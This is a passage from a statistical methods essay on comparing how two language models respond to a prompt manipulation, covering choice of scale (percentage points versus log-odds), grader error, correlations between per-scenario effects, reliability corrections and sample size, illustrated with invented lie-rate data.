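A claim that the manipulation affects model A and has no effect on model B would also hold on any scale, because an effect of zero in points is also zero in log-odds. But no data can show that an effect is exactly zero. Hudson and Shojaie propose testing instead whether the larger effect is more than a chosen multiple of the smaller. This claim is testable, but whether it holds again depends on the scale.

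### Floors and ceilings

A rate of 2% can fall by at most 2 points. If a warning in the system prompt lowers model A's rate from 50% to 30% and model B's from 2% to 1%, model B looks almost unaffected in points, even though the warning halved its rate. The changes in log-odds are similar, at −0.85 for A and −0.70 for B. The same problem occurs near 100%. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as the most visible cases of a more general problem, because different scales can lead to different conclusions even when every rate is well away from 0% and 100%.

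A ceiling may affect the comparison between models in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026). Cohen and Kincaid adapted a psychological test that measures how much harder it is to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype, such as pairing "female" with "career". Reversing the stereotyped pairing lowered the rate of correct sorting by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 in GPT-5. They also calculated effects in log-odds but tabulated only the differences in probability, which they describe as robust near the ceiling. Differences in probability are easy to read there but compressed. If one model started at 99% correct and another at 99.9%, the same fall of 2.35 log-odds would appear as 8.6 points in the first and 0.9 in the second. The table therefore cannot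 show how much of the gap between the models comes from their starting points.

Switching to log-odds creates a different problem when the behavior is rare. A model with a true rate of 2% will show no occurrences in two thirds of cells with 20 trials, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count of each outcome. A cell with no occurrences then gets log-odds of −3.7 if it has 20 trials and −5.3 if it has 100, so the estimated effect depends partly on how many trials the experimenter ran. A logistic regression avoids this correction by combining information across scenarios, but it also has few occurrences to estimate from when nearly every cell has none.

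A better solution, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call *matching*, is to design the study so that the models start from similar rates. For example, a researcher comparing forgetting in older and younger people can first give each person enough time to learn half of a list. With language models, the experimenter can run the control condition on a large pool of candidate scenarios and keep those where both models show the behaviour at a similar, moderate rate. The main study then needs fresh control trials, because some scenarios will have been selected partly by chance, and reusing the selection trials would make the control rates look more alike than they are. Matching also narrows the claim, since the selected scenarios don't represent the whole pool.

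### The product coefficient in a logistic regression

A logistic regression has the same terms as the linear one, with log-odds in place of the rate:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × condition + b₃ × (model × condition)

With model B and control coded as 0, the opening example gives b₀ = −3.89, b₁ = 3.89, b₂ = 1.69 and b₃ = −0.85. The product coefficient, b₃, is negative, yet the difference in differences is +12 points, so an analyst who read b₃ as the difference in differences would get the direction wrong. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) makes the same point about nonlinear regressions in general. It adds that standard software does not test the interaction in probabilities, because the p-value it prints is for b₃.

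If b₃ were zero, the effects would still differ in points. Model A would rise by 1.69 log-odds, from 50% to about 84%, and the difference in differences would be about 26 points. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) reports that 72 articles in 13 economics journals used interaction terms in such models between 1980 and 2000, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly. The paper also points out that exponentiating b₃ gives a ratio of two odds ratios, not a single odds ratio. Here that ratio is 2.33 for model A divided by 5.44 for model B, or 0.43.

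To get the difference in differences, the analyst converts the regression's predictions back to probabilities and subtracts those. If F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, then:

difference in differences = F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − F(b₀ + b₁) − F(b₀ + b₂) + F(b₀)

For the example this is .70 − .50 − .10 + .02 = .12. If the regression includes terms for each scenario, the analyst calculates the four probabilities and their contrast for each scenario, then averages the contrasts. The standard error can come from the *delta method*, which calculates how much the result would change with small changes in each coefficient and combines this with the coefficients' estimated variances and covariances, which must allow for clustering by scenario, as in the linear case. If there are enough scenarios, the analyst can instead resample whole scenarios and repeat the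 calculation.

In the blog post *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) describes an objection by the econometrician William Greene that an average interaction can be close to meaningless. In Simonsohn's example, the interaction is +.11 in one part of the data and −.08 in another, and the average of +.015 describes neither. Here the average over scenarios is the quantity of interest, but a plot of the individual contrasts would reveal such a pattern. When the design is balanced and the question is about points, the scenario-level test gives the answer directly, without the need to convert results from a logistic regression.

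### Why pooling changes odds ratios

Log-odds can also create a difference between two models that respond identically. Suppose the manipulation raises both models' log-odds by 2 in every scenario. Model A's control rate is 50% in every scenario. Model B's control log-odds are −3 in half the scenarios and +3 in the other half, so its overall control rate is also 50%.

| | A, every scenario | B, low half | B, high half | B, pooled |
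|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rate | 50.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| Treatment rate | 88.1% | 26.9% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Effect (points) | 38.1 | 22.2 | 4.1 | 13.1 |
| Effect (log-odds) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.54 |

A logistic regression on the pooled trials gives a shift of 2.00 for model A and 0.54 for model B. The gap arises because pooling averages the rates, and the log-odds of an average rate generally differ from the average of the log-odds. Unequal cell sizes are not the cause, since every cell has the same number of trials. Under treatment, model B's log-odds are −1 in one half and 5 in the other, which average 2, but its average rate of 63.1% has log-odds of only 0.54. In percentage points, the pooled effect is the average of the effects in the two halves (22.2 and 4.1 average 13.1). In log-odds, the pooled effect can fall outside the range of the two halves' effects. Statisticians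 call the odds ratio *non-collapsible* for this reason.

Clustered standard errors change only the uncertainty around the coefficient, so they do not remove the false difference of 1.46, which would be highly significant with enough scenarios. The regression needs a separate intercept for every combination of model and scenario. With enough trials in each cell, both estimated shifts then approach 2. A single intercept per scenario, shared by both models, is not enough, because the scenarios that are far apart for model B are all alike for model A. That regression would estimate shifts of about 2.4 and 0.7.

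A mixed-effects logistic regression can mislead in the opposite direction when the analyst converts its results to probabilities. If the analyst sets model B's random terms to zero, the regression predicts that the manipulation would raise the rate by 38 points. That prediction is for a scenario in the middle of the range, with control log-odds of 0. Model B has no such scenarios, and its true average effect is 13 points. To estimate the average effect correctly, the analyst has to calculate the probabilities across the whole range of scenarios and then average them.

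### Models with different amounts of randomness

Sociologists call the same problem *unobserved heterogeneity*. Anything that affects the outcome but is missing from a logistic regression shrinks the coefficients of the included variables, even if it is unrelated to them. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, simulated a variable with a true coefficient of 1 and left a second, unrelated variable out of the regression. As the omitted variable's coefficient rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the average estimate for the first fell from 0.95 to 0.84 to 0.61. Mood regards the smaller coefficients as valid descriptions of how the rate changes in the population as a whole, while the larger ones come closer to describing the change for an individual. But comparing coefficients between groups can mislead if the regression leaves out more for one group than for another.

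In Mood's explanation, an underlying tendency produces the behaviour whenever it passes a threshold. The tendency has a systematic part, which the manipulation shifts, and a random part. Since nobody observes the tendency, logistic regression assumes a fixed spread for the random part. Its coefficient therefore estimates the shift divided by the ratio of the true spread to the assumed spread. If two language models have the same shift but one has half the spread of the other, its coefficient is twice as large.

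*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how a difference in unexplained variation could affect a real comparison. Among 301 male and 177 female biochemists, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a significant difference (p ≈ .02). But the women's careers may also have varied more for reasons outside the regression. When Allison allowed this unexplained variation to differ between the sexes, the evidence that articles had different effects weakened (p ≈ .08). Unequal variation can shrink or enlarge a coefficient but cannot change its sign, so it cannot explain effects in opposite directions.

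For language models, the effect of randomness on log-odds can be calculated exactly. When a model answers with a single word, yes or no, it computes a score for each word, and the log-odds of yes are the yes score minus the no score, divided by the temperature. A manipulation that raises this difference in scores by 1 therefore raises the log-odds by 1 at a temperature of 1, and by 2 at a temperature of 0.5. Two copies of the same model at different temperatures would show a clear interaction in log-odds. Two different models at the same temperature can show the same kind of interaction if training has made one model's answers less random.

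Measuring the effect in percentage points does not avoid this problem. If the manipulation moves the difference in scores from −0.5 to 0.5, the rate rises by 24 points at a temperature of 1 and by 46 points at 0.5. If it moves the difference from −3 to −2, the rate rises by 7.2 points at a temperature of 1 and by 1.6 points at 0.5. The copy at 0.5, which is more deterministic, therefore shows a larger effect than the other copy when the rate is near 50% and a smaller one when the rate is near zero.

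Allison's correction needs at least one other variable that affects both groups equally, as a reference for comparing their spread. A study with one manipulation has no such variable. An experimenter could add a second manipulation, but would have to assume that both models respond to it equally, which is the kind of claim the study is meant to test. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that Allison's method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009) compares the groups' predicted probabilities instead of their coefficients. This removes the need to know the spread, but it returns to a scale with floors and ceilings.

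### Choosing a scale

Percentage points suit questions about consequences. In 1,000 threatened conversations, the threat in the opening example produces 200 additional lies from model A and 80 from model B, and someone deciding which model to deploy can use those numbers directly. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, the risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high with smoking alone, 10.2 times with asbestos alone and 43.1 times with both. The figure for both would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and 30.9 if they added, and the data were consistent with the additive figure. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, so the additive scale was the relevant one, and on that scale the data gave no reason for a special programme.

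Log-odds suit questions about a tendency that the rate measures only indirectly. If a threat affects that tendency equally in every model, a model that starts at 50% will still move more percentage points than one that starts at 2%. Simonsohn calls such interactions *mechanical*, because they come from the shape of the scale, and distinguishes them from *conceptual* ones, in which one variable changes how another works. To test whether text messages to parents help students get an A, Simonsohn would use probabilities, since students who were going to get an A anyway cannot gain. If the grade is only a proxy for a student's involvement, Simonsohn would use the logistic coefficient. Statistical Horizons' *In Defense of Logit* similarly notes that linear regression may find interactions that a logistic regression would not need.

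Comparing models on the log-odds scale assumes that the manipulation adds a constant amount on that scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues reject the idea that a convenient statistical transformation is automatically the psychologically meaningful one, and doubt that a single proper scale exists. We have even less reason to expect one for a behaviour such as lying, which a language model may reach through a long chain of text. Log-odds are a reasonable default for comparing models with different control rates, but they do not directly measure susceptibility.

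Reporting the change in both percentage points and log-odds takes little work, and it is most informative when the two scales agree, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on which one is used. If the range between one model's two rates also lies inside the other model's range, the conclusion holds on every scale that increases with the rate. When the two scales disagree, as in the opening example, "the threat affected A more" is too vague to be true or false. It is accurate to say that the threat caused more additional lies in model A and a larger proportional rise in the odds of lying in model B, and to give all four rates. An analyst who names the main scale before seeing the data also won't be tempted to pick the one with the smaller p-value.

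### When the grader is more accurate on one model

Each rate so far has been the true rate at which the behaviour occurs. What a study records is the rate at which a grader, often another language model acting as a *judge*, marks it as present. A judge makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of trials with the behaviour that it marks correctly, and its *specificity* is the share of trials without the behaviour that it marks correctly. If the true rate is p, then:

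recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the judge's error rates are the same under control and treatment, the first term is also the same, so it cancels when one condition's measured rate is subtracted from the other's. The measured effect is therefore the true effect multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the next example, this multiplier is .9 for model A's replies and .6 for model B's, perhaps because model B writes longer and more hedged answers.

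| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rates | Recorded rates | True effect (points) | Recorded effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .95 | .95 | 40% to 60% | 41% to 59% | 20 | 18 |
| Model B | .70 | .90 | 40% to 60% | 34% to 46% | 20 | 12 |

The manipulation affects both models equally, but the study records a difference of 6 points. The judge makes this error in every scenario, so adding scenarios would only make the false difference more statistically significant. The same judge could also hide a real difference. If the true effects were 20 points for model A and 30 for model B, the judge would record 18 points for both.

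This can happen even when accuracy is equal. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of trials, a judge that never marks it as present is right 95% of the time, but its multiplier is zero, so it records no effect whatever the manipulation does.

A judge whose error rates change with the condition can make a manipulation appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that model B's true rate of deception is 40% with and without a threat, and that the judge's sensitivity is .95 in both conditions. If the judge misclassifies more innocent replies as deceptive when it is shown the threat, so that its specificity falls from .95 to .85, the recorded rate rises from 41% to 47%. If model A's true rate is also constant and the judge classifies its replies correctly in both conditions, only model B will appear to respond to the threat.

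Grading errors distort log-odds especially when the true rate is near zero. In the opening example, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of .95 for both models would record lie rates rising from 50% to 68% for model A and from 6.8% to 14% for model B. The difference in differences would shrink only a little, from 12 points to 10.8. But the effect in log-odds would fall from 0.85 to 0.75 for model A and from 1.69 to 0.80 for model B. Most of the lies recorded for model B under control would be false alarms, which hide how low its true rate is.

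### Checking the grader

The most useful check is to have people label a random sample of replies from each of the four combinations of model and condition, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labels from one model, or from the control condition alone, cannot be used to check whether the judge's errors differ between groups. The analyst subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate in each group, then takes the difference in differences of these gaps. In the table above, the gap goes from +1 to −1 points for model A and from −6 to −14 for model B. These changes of −2 and −8 differ by 6 points, which is the whole of the false difference. This calculation works even if the judge's errors vary with the condition, but it assumes that the human labels are right, or at least that human errors do not follow the same pattern.

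A correction based on few labels is imprecise. With 100 labelled replies that contain the behaviour and 100 that do not, the estimate of .6 for model B's multiplier has a 95% interval from about .49 to .71. Dividing the recorded 12 points by those limits gives a true effect of 17 to 24 points, before counting uncertainty in the 12 points. An analysis that corrects for the judge should include this uncertainty in its standard error.

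Having a second judge grade the same replies costs less than collecting human labels. If the difference in differences changes a lot, the result depends on the grader, as it did in at least one published comparison. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that the result doesn't depend on the grader, because both can make the same mistakes, particularly if they come from the same developer or use the same grading instructions.

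Hiding the condition from the judge removes one source of error. With the model's name removed, the judge can often mark the reply alone or alongside the control prompt. This does not always hide the condition, since a model may quote the threat from the treatment prompt in its reply. The experimenter can measure how much the prompt affects the judge's verdicts by having the judge mark the same replies twice, once with the control prompt and once with the treatment prompt. Because the replies are the same, any consistent change in the verdicts comes from the judge. For some behaviours, whether a reply is right or wrong depends partly on the treatment prompt, and only human labels can then separate a biased verdict from a correct one.

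Refusals need a separate category from wrong answers. Cohen and Kincaid analysed validity and correctness separately, because counting refusals as errors can bias the estimated effect. GPT-5 gave a valid answer in 75 of 80 trials in every block, so its refusal rate did not vary with the manipulation. If one model had refused more often under treatment, a grader that marked refusals as errors would have recorded the extra refusals as lower accuracy.

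## What a correlation between per-scenario effects shows

The tests so far compare the two models' mean effects, so they don't show whether the same scenarios affect both models, the third question in the first section. Researchers usually measure this with the correlation, r, between the models' per-scenario effects. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the scenarios that affect model A most also affect model B most.

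The calculation of r for the invented data starts with each effect's deviation from its model's mean effect. Multiplying the two models' deviations in each of the eight scenarios and adding the products gives 1,250. The sums of squared deviations are 3,400 for model A and 1,800 for model B, so r = 1,250 / √(3,400 × 1,800) = .51.

Eight scenarios are too few to estimate the true correlation precisely. The standard interval uses Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(S − 3) for S scenarios. The 95% interval here runs from −.31 to .89, so the models' effects might be nearly proportional or slightly opposed. With the same r from 50 scenarios, it would run from .26 to .69.

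Calculating r removes each model's mean and divides by its spread, so r doesn't measure how strongly either model responds. Adding 30 points to each of model A's effects or halving all of model B's would leave r at .51. This means r can equal 1 even when one model is half as responsive as the other. Conversely, if the manipulation raised both models' rates by exactly 20 points in every scenario, the models would respond identically, but r would tend to be near zero because the observed effects would vary across scenarios only by chance in the draws.

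### How r enters the interaction test

The correlation does affect how precisely a study can compare the means. Each interaction contrast is a difference between two effects, so its variance is:

Var(contrast) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is r multiplied by the two standard deviations. In the invented data, the variance of the differences between the models' effects is 486 + 257 − 2 × 179 ≈ 386, and its square root is the 19.6-point standard deviation used in the scenario-level test. In the next table, the two models' effects stay the same and only r changes. The first and last rows are the reshuffled versions of the data from the first section.

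| r | Standard deviation of contrasts (points) | Standard error of the 12.5-point difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.86 | 36.7 | 13.0 | .37 |
| 0 | 27.3 | 9.6 | .24 |
| .51 | 19.6 | 6.9 | .115 |
| .95 | 8.5 | 3.0 | .004 |

A reader can use the same relation to run the test when a paper leaves it out. If the paper reports r and each model's mean effect, with standard errors calculated across the same scenarios, then the squared standard error of the difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B. For the invented data, standard errors of 7.79 and 5.67 and an r of .51 again give a standard error of 6.9 for the difference. The r must be the correlation between the observed effects, with no correction for noise, because the standard errors describe the observed scatter.

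### Trial noise pulls r toward zero

The two models' draws are independent, so on average trial noise adds nothing to the covariance between their effects. It does add to both variances, which are in the denominator of r. The observed correlation is therefore closer to zero than the true one, roughly as follows:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance in a model's per-scenario effects that is not sampling noise. *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (Spearman, 1904) corrects the observed r for this noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Some eminent authorities rejected the formula at first. Spearman (1910) defended it, arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well people measured two things as on the things themselves.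 *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same shrinkage and warns that more observations alone do not remove it. The observations here are scenarios, so adding more of them only narrows the interval around a correlation that is too low. Adding trials per cell moves the correlation toward its true value.

With 100 trials per cell, noise accounts for about 38 of the 486 squared points of variance in model A's effects and 41 of the 257 in model B's. The reliabilities are therefore .92 and .84, and correcting for the noise raises r from .51 to .57. Scaling the limits of the interval by the same factor gives −.35 to just over 1, so the corrected estimate is larger but no more certain.

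Now suppose the same rates came from 20 trials per cell. The noise variance would be five times as large, reducing the reliabilities to .61 and .20. Even if the true effects were perfectly correlated, we would expect an r of only about .35. The observed .51 is higher, so Spearman's formula corrects it to 1.44, an impossible value for a correlation. The formula assumes that the noise in the two models' effects is uncorrelated. This would be true over many scenarios, but in any particular eight the noise can be correlated by chance. A corrected value above 1 means that the data are too noisy for the correction, and lowering it to 1 and reporting a perfect correlation would hide that.

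Such values are common when reliability is low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. They averaged each measure over two training runs. Spearman's correction gave a correlation above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. The formula divides by an estimate that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation has infinite mean squared error when both reliability estimates are positive, even if r and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

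Their alternative corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and it uses the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals to do so. In simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from .105 to .048. In the invented data, the same logic would leave the correlation uncorrected at 20 trials per cell, because model B's effects vary barely more than they would from noise alone (p of about .3). At 100 trials per cell, it would raise the correlation only from .51 to about .52, because with eight scenarios the confidence intervals extend close to 1.

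### Estimating the reliability

Each reliability above is one minus the ratio of the sampling variance to the observed variance of the effects. The binomial formula gives the sampling variance as the sum of p(1 − p)/k for the control and treatment rates, averaged over scenarios. Dividing by k − 1 instead of k removes a small bias. At 20 trials per cell, this changes the reliabilities to .59 and .16, and the "corrected" correlation from 1.44 to 1.65.

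Another method is to split the trials. The analyst divides every cell's trials at random into two halves, calculates each model's effects separately in each half, and correlates the halves across scenarios. That correlation is the reliability of effects based on k/2 trials. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability for all k:

full reliability = 2 × half reliability / (1 + half reliability)

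If the halves of model B's 100 trials correlated at .72, the full set would have a reliability of .84. The control trials need splitting too, because two halves that share a control rate also share its noise. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) avoids converting from half to full reliability by using halves throughout. It correlates one observer's halves with the other's, takes the geometric mean, and divides by the geometric mean of the two within-observer correlations. Every correlation is based on half the trials, so the effect of the noise cancels in the division.

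Binomial variance assumes independent draws. Comparing split halves can reveal some violations of this assumption, for instance when the halves were collected on different days and the developer updated the model in between. But with eight scenarios, the correlation between halves is as uncertain as r. Averaging over many random splits removes the variation due to the choice of split, but not the uncertainty from having so few scenarios.

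### Strong average effects with unreliable differences

A large, consistent mean effect does not guarantee reliable per-scenario effects. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed this for psychological tasks whose average effects almost always replicate. They gave students seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart, and measured how consistently each task ranked them. In the flanker task, people respond to an arrow surrounded by others that point the same way or the opposite way. In the first study, response times had a reliability of .74 with matching arrows and .66 with conflicting ones, but the effect, which is the difference between the two, had a reliability of only .40. The tendency to process a large shape faster than its small parts was highly robust on average, but its estimated reliability was zero.

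This happens because variation between people enlarges the standard error in a t-test but counts as signal in a reliability coefficient. An effect that is nearly the same for everyone therefore gives a strong t-test result but a low reliability, since the measured differences between people are mostly noise. Subtracting one condition from another also removes stable differences in people's overall speed, while the measurement errors of both conditions remain.

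Scenarios take the place of people in this design. At 20 trials per cell, reliability is .81 for model B's control rates and .73 for its treatment rates, but .20 for its effects. Subtracting the control rates from the treatment rates removes most of the differences between scenarios that made the rates reliable. If a manipulation added 20 points in every scenario, then with eight scenarios and 100 trials per cell, the mean effect would be about nine standard errors from zero, but the effects would have zero reliability and r would be meaningless.

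Hedge and colleagues also report that correcting for unreliability raised the correlation between flanker effects in response time and in errors from .29 to .50, and the correlation between two measures of stopping a response from .52 to .90. They present the corrected values as illustrations, not as a basis for inference. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* warns that poor reliability also shrinks group differences, though some researchers have treated it as harmless when comparing groups. In a comparison of two models, this warning applies to standardised effects, because they are divided by a standard deviation that includes noise. Noise makes a difference in percentage points less precise but doesn't change its expected size.

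### Estimating the correlation directly

A hierarchical regression can estimate the true correlation without a separate correction for noise. It treats each scenario's two true effects as a pair drawn from a joint distribution with two means, two variances and a correlation, and the observed counts as noisy draws based on those effects. This gives a posterior distribution for the correlation that stays between −1 and 1.

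*Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) uses these regressions because trial noise in 24 existing tasks was about eight times as large as the true variation between people. Noise this large greatly shrank the correlations and made Spearman's corrections unstable. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) presents a related method for estimating correlations, with uncertainty that reflects both the number of trials per person and the number of people.

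The regression cannot make up for having few units. *Identifying relationships between cognitive processes across tasks, contexts, and time* (2019) reports that correlations were hard to estimate with fairly few people, even with a lot of data on each, and that several that looked strong were not statistically reliable. The prior can also bias the estimate. In simulations by Yang and Rouder (2026), reported in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, three common priors all recovered the true correlation in simple cases when their settings matched the truth, but one, the inverse Wishart, was strongly biased when its assumed variance was wrong. With eight scenarios, the posterior for r will be wide and, as with τ, will depend partly on the prior.

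### Other sources of correlation

Corrections for noise assume that the covariance between the models' effects comes from the manipulation itself. Several other things can produce it.

**Shared headroom.** Two models' effects can correlate because both models reach a ceiling in the same scenarios. Suppose both models go from 95% to 100% in half of the scenarios. In the other half, they start at 40%, and their effects average 30 points and vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation over all scenarios is .76, although the models share only the pattern of headroom. In the invented data, leaving out scenarios 6 and 7, where both models start at 65% or higher, lowers r from .51 to .37. The remaining six scenarios are too few to tell whether headroom is the reason, but with more scenarios, researchers could check by calculating r separately within groups that have similar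 control rates.

If both models react to a template, every scenario written from it repeats the same agreement. Averaging the invented effects within each of the four scenario families from the earlier sections gives an r of .41, but with only four points, the interval runs from −.91 to .98.

A single scenario can change r considerably. Leaving out one invented scenario at a time gives values from .37 to .67, and an extreme scenario can have a much larger effect. If a ninth scenario raised both models' rates by 90 points, r would rise to .81. The rank correlation would change less, from .67 to .77. An outlier can also inflate the reliability, which makes the correlation look better supported than it is. In Hedge and colleagues' study, leaving out one participant lowered the reliability of one task from .82 to .74, and of another from .70 to .56.

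**Shared judge errors.** The same judge normally marks both models' replies. If the wording of some threats makes it mark honest replies as deceptive, both models' recorded effects rise in those scenarios. Suppose the models' true effects are unrelated and each set has a standard deviation of 10 points. An error of 20 points in half of the scenarios would then give an r of about .5 between the recorded effects. More trials do not remove the error, and split-half reliability counts it as signal because it is the same in both halves. One remedy is to calculate r with a different judge for each model, which leaves only the errors that the judges share. Li and Ni do something similar with training runs. Errors in their two measures correlated at .28 when both came from the same run, so they correlate measures from different runs. The interaction contrast still needs one judge for both models.

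Researchers sometimes compare two manipulations on one model and subtract the same control rate from both treatment rates in each scenario. A control rate that is too low by chance then makes both effects too large. If neither manipulation did anything and all cells had equal noise, the two sets of effects would still correlate at .5. Splitting the control trials and using half for each manipulation removes the problem. The same noise also produces a negative correlation between effects and control rates, which is −.71 under pure noise. An apparent tendency for a manipulation to work best where the behaviour is rare may therefore be an artefact. Neither problem arises when correlating model A's effects with model B's, because the models have separate control trials.

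### Similar scores without similar responses

Published studies often correlate raw scores, but a high correlation between scores does not imply that a manipulation has similar effects on both models. The invented models' control rates correlate at .99 because the same scenarios produce more of the behaviour in both, yet the manipulation's effects on them correlate at only .51.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models to judge up to 105 moral stories in six languages. When the models answered by choosing between two labelled statements, the story scores of different models in the same language correlated at .81 on average. Much of this correlation arises because all the models condemn serious violations and accept harmless acts. On violations alone, which every model condemns, the correlation was .46.

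To see what else the models share, Huang and colleagues subtracted the average of all eight models from each story's scores. The correlation between different models fell from .81 to −.12. Subtracting the average makes the eight remaining scores for each story add up to zero, which forces the correlations between models to average about −1/7, or −.14, if their variances are similar. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that the models disagree beyond the consensus, and Huang and colleagues treat it as a reference value constrained by the subtraction. Scores from the same model in two different languages still correlated at .56, which shows that a model has a pattern of its own.

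These are raw judgments, but the same step can be useful for effects. With many models, subtracting the average effect in each scenario shows whether models A and B resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. With only two models it is useless, because their deviations from the average are exact opposites, so r is always −1.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 descriptions of good and bad acts so that a small change in the text greatly altered its meaning. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted ones. About half of 374 people rated each version on a scale from −4 to 4, and four language models rated both. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at .97 to .99 on the original wordings and at .46 to .64 on the new ones.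 The average absolute shift in ratings was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 to 1.25 points for the models.

The near-perfect correlations came largely from the difference between good acts and bad ones. Schröder and colleagues published the average ratings of each item by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini's average rating for every original item is within about one point of an end of the scale. The correlation with human ratings is .99 over all 30 items, but .56 among the 14 bad acts and −.09 among the 16 good ones.

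The same published averages give a correlation of .48 between the two sets of shifts, with an interval from .15 to .72. This is the counterpart of r in this section. Within the bad acts the shifts correlate at −.02, and within the good ones at .12. Rewording made every bad act look better to people and every good act look worse, and the starting point largely fixed those directions, because a rating near one end of the scale can hardly move except toward the other. Beyond direction, these data give no sign that the rewordings that moved people most also moved GPT-4o-mini most.

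### A near-zero correlation that noise could explain

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt, such as "academic" or "plain", affected five models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Malmqvist ranked the adjectives, which take the place of scenarios here, by their impact on each model and correlated the rankings. The correlations were near zero between models from different developers, for example .123 between Microsoft's phi-3 and Meta's Llama-3-70B, and −.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The correlation was .440 between o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI. Malmqvist concludes that related models share sensitivities, while unrelated models' reactions are largely uncorrelated.

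That conclusion requires reliable rankings. The study asked each model 285 questions 200 times each, for a total of 57,000 calls per model, with a different random set of adjectives each time. For each question, a regression had to estimate 100 adjective effects from only 200 answers scored as right or wrong. Impact was the average size of those estimates, ignoring their sign. Noise does not cancel in such an average, so even an adjective with no effect would have a positive impact.

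Some of the published figures suggest that noise is a serious problem. For phi-3, the top ten adjectives account for 13% of the total impact, compared with the 10% expected if all adjectives had equal impact. Malmqvist also ranked the adjectives for two of the models on a second benchmark of 50 questions. Each model's new ranking had almost no correlation with its earlier one (.002 for phi-3 and .019 for Llama-3-70B). Malmqvist takes this to mean that rankings depend on the task, which is possible, but unreliable rankings would give the same result. Either way, a ranking that does not predict the same model's ranking on other questions is poor evidence that two models differ.

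The .440 correlation between the rankings for o3 and GPT-4o-mini is harder to attribute to noise, because independent noise pulls correlations toward zero. With 100 adjectives, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .27 to .59, so both rankings probably contain some signal. The correlation could still be higher than the others because these two rankings are more reliable, even if the two models are no more alike. Malmqvist reports no split-half check, which could be done without new data by ranking the adjectives separately on two halves of the 285 questions and comparing the rankings.

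The correlation also concerns only the size of the effects, not their direction. Malmqvist found that "academic" helped o3 most and harmed GPT-4o-mini most, so the same word can strongly affect both models in opposite directions.

### What r says about shared mechanisms

If the effects are reliable and headroom and judge errors have been ruled out, a high r shows that some feature of the scenarios predicts how both models respond. That feature might be how credible a threat is, or how easily a model can comply with it. A shared explanation is then plausible, but both models read the same text and may react to the same feature through different internal processes. The agreement could also arise because one model was trained on the other's output, or both were trained on similar data.

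A low r has more possible explanations. The effects may be too noisy or too uniform to correlate, which can be checked from their reliabilities. If both models' effects are reliable and r is still low over many scenarios, no single feature of the scenarios can account for most of the variation in both models' effects, measured in percentage points. The mechanism may still be the same. In the earlier example, a shift of 2 log-odds raised a rate of 50% by 38 points but a rate of about 95% by only 4. If model A started at 50% and model B at 95% in half of the scenarios, and the other way round in the rest, r would be −1 even though the manipulation shifted both models by 2 log-odds in every scenario.

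An experiment can test a proposed mechanism more directly than r can. If the manipulation had large effects on model A in scenarios 2 and 5 because the threats were credible, then making those threats less credible should shrink the effects. If model B also responds to credibility, then making the threats more credible in scenarios where it barely reacted should increase the effects on model B.

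## How many scenarios and trials are needed, and how to show that two models respond alike

With eight scenarios, almost every estimate from the invented dataset has been imprecise. If the true difference in differences were the observed 12.5 points, the scenario-level t-test in a repeat study with eight new scenarios and 100 trials per cell would give a significant result only about one time in three. This probability is the study's *power*, and an experimenter can calculate it before running any trials.

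### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models' scores. To detect a difference between two effects instead, the variance of the interaction contrast takes the place of the variance of the score gap:

S = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + v/k) / (target difference)²

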